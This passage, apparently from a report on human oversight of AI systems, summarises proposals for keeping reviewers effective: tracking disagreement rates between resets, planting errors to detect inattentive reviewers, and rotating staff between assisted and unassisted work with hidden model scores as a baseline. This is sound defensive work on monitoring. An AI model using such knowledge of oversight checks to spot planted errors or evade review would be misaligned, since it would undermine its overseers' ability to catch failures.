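Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking, between resets, how often reviewers disagree with an AI system. A falling rate could mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped paying attention, and planted errors can help distinguish the two. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before a failure gets through, so waiting for a serious mistake is a poor test. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted work to prevent fatigue. If the model scored the unassisted cases without showing reviewers the scores, the rotation would also give the developer a fresh baseline for compliance and reliance.
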